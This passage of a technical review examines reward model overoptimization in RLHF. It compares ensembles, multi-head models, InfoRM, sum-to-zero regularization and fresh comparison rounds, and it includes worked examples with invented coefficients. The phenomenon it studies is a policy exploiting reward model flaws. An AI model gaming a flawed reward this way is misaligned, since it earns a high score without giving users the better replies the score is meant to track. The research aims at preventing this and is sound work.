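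The experiment also violates the theory's main assumption, that rewards are independent. The test prompts and practically all the replies to them were new. If rewards were independent, no reward model could have learned anything about those replies, and optimization would have gained nothing. All the improvement that Aouad and colleagues measured therefore came from generalisation. The logarithmic law may describe well how generalisation improves with data, but the proof does not explain why, and it does not rule out a large advantage for networks that generalise better. It is also unclear whether the same curve holds for harmlessness, because the prompts were ordinary user requests, about a third of them on coding.

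### More robustness from reward models of the same size

Parameter count does not seem to be the only source of a reward model's robustness to overoptimization. Several other changes have also made reward models much more robust, though rarely on harmlessness data.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. *Mean optimization* uses the average score. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

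$$R = \bar{r} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5)$$

Suppose five reward models score a flawed reply 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, with the last score high because the fifth model has a weakness the others lack. All five give a better reply 1.2. The flawed reply has the higher average, 1.4 to 1.2, but it scores lower than the better reply under worst-case optimization (0.9) and under the uncertainty penalty with λ = 0.5 (about 1.08).

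With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three methods raised the final gold score of best-of-n by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With 25% of the labels flipped, the gain reached about 75%, though the abstract gives 70% as the maximum. Averaging still led to overoptimization with the flipped labels, while the other two methods avoided it. As in the team's comparison of sizes, part of the improvement may come from avoiding a decline in the single model's score that stopping earlier would also have prevented.

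Combining reward models still helped when each had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy. The gains from larger reward models and from ensembles appear to be additive, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors. However, five reward models have five times the parameters of one, and the study includes no single reward model of the same total size.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* comes closer to holding size fixed. It replaces three reward models with one 1.3-billion-parameter network that has three output layers, each producing its own score. The extra layers are tiny, but this version reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. The benefit therefore seems to come more from exposing disagreement between the scores than from extra capacity. Neither method can correct an error that every score shares,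 and both studies used general instructions instead of red-teaming prompts.

InfoRM, Miao and colleagues' method for filtering out information irrelevant to preferences, is the exception because it did use harmlessness data. It led the standard run by 56 to 64 points on harmlessness prompts, but adding a KL penalty to the standard run removed most or all of that lead. On those prompts, a crude limit on optimization therefore did nearly as well as the better reward model.

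Another approach targets extreme scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace these scores to the hidden state, the list of numbers that the reward model produces at the end of a reply and converts into a score. Training on comparisons favours wide score gaps between good and bad replies, and the network widens them partly by making some hidden states much larger in magnitude than others. The researchers argue that this makes the reward model overconfident and less reliable on unfamiliar text.

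Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization*, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{comparison} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(r_{good,i}+r_{bad,i}\bigr)\right)^{2}$$

Here B is the number of comparisons in a training batch, and the bracket holds the average of all the scores in that batch. A batch of one comparison with scores of 5 and 3 would have a penalty of 16λ. Scores of 1 and −1 would have no penalty, although the gap between them, and therefore the comparison loss, is the same. Scores of 10 and −10 would have no penalty either, so the method discourages averages far from zero more directly than it discourages large scores.

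Hong and colleagues applied this change in the loss to 8-billion-parameter reward models and used them to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy on difficult comparisons rose by more than 5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, replies became 40% shorter and the win rate rose by 7%. More stable reply length was also the most visible advantage of the 72-billion-parameter reward model in Nvidia's experiment, so changing the loss can produce some of the same benefits as a larger reward model.

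That success may not carry over to other settings. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on reward models that judge replies about images, and left it out of the final recipe. *reWordBench* (2025) gives a more specific warning about harmlessness. It trained a reward model to withstand rewording and other changes to its input, which made the model more robust in general, except on safety examples. The paper says this is probably because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. Robustness seems to depend on the training data, and general preference data may do little to make a reward model robust on red-teaming prompts.

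### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

A developer can also pause training, have people compare replies from the latest policy, and train a new reward model before continuing. The new comparisons then cover the kinds of replies the policy now gives.

Bai and colleagues tested whether adding comparisons from later models improves training, keeping the sizes of the policy and reward model and the number of comparisons roughly constant. They trained one 52-billion-parameter policy using about 44,000 comparisons, all between replies from the initial model. They trained another using about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from best-of-n models and 15,000 from policies that had already gone through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, a result that neither more parameters nor more data can explain.

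Two other explanations are possible. The team drew some of its training prompts from the comparisons, so the two policies also trained on different conversations. The researchers also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons more accurate. Even so, this is the best evidence that the location of the data matters independently of size.

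Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeated rounds from their PPO formula. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding them up gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

The last term is the gain from fresh data. It grows with β, so fresh data helps most when the reward model deteriorates quickly. The coefficients from the earlier invented example, with α = 1 and d ≈ 4.5, show how this interacts with size:

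| Reward model | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Small, β = 0.4 | 1.79 | 3.04 |
| Large, β = 0.3 | 2.46 | 3.40 |

In this example, a second round with the small reward model helps more than switching to the large one. The two improvements also overlap, because there is less need to replace a reward model that deteriorates slowly.

OpenAI did not test the estimate, and it must fail for large k because the PPO formula breaks down at short distances. The estimate also assumes that distances add up and that α and β stay the same in every round. The assumption about α and β looks optimistic given Anthropic's results. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons between the initial model's replies, 70% on those from best-of-n models and 67% on those from RLHF policies. As policies improve, their replies become harder to tell apart, so each new reward model has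 a harder task than the last.

None of this evidence concerns harmlessness, because Anthropic's comparison was limited to helpfulness and its latest batch of data contained no red-teaming. Collecting fresh rounds of comparisons might also work less well for harmlessness. RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied, which is why the team collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. If a policy refuses nearly every red-teaming prompt in the same words, people will be choosing between identical refusals, and a new reward model will learn almost nothing from their choices.
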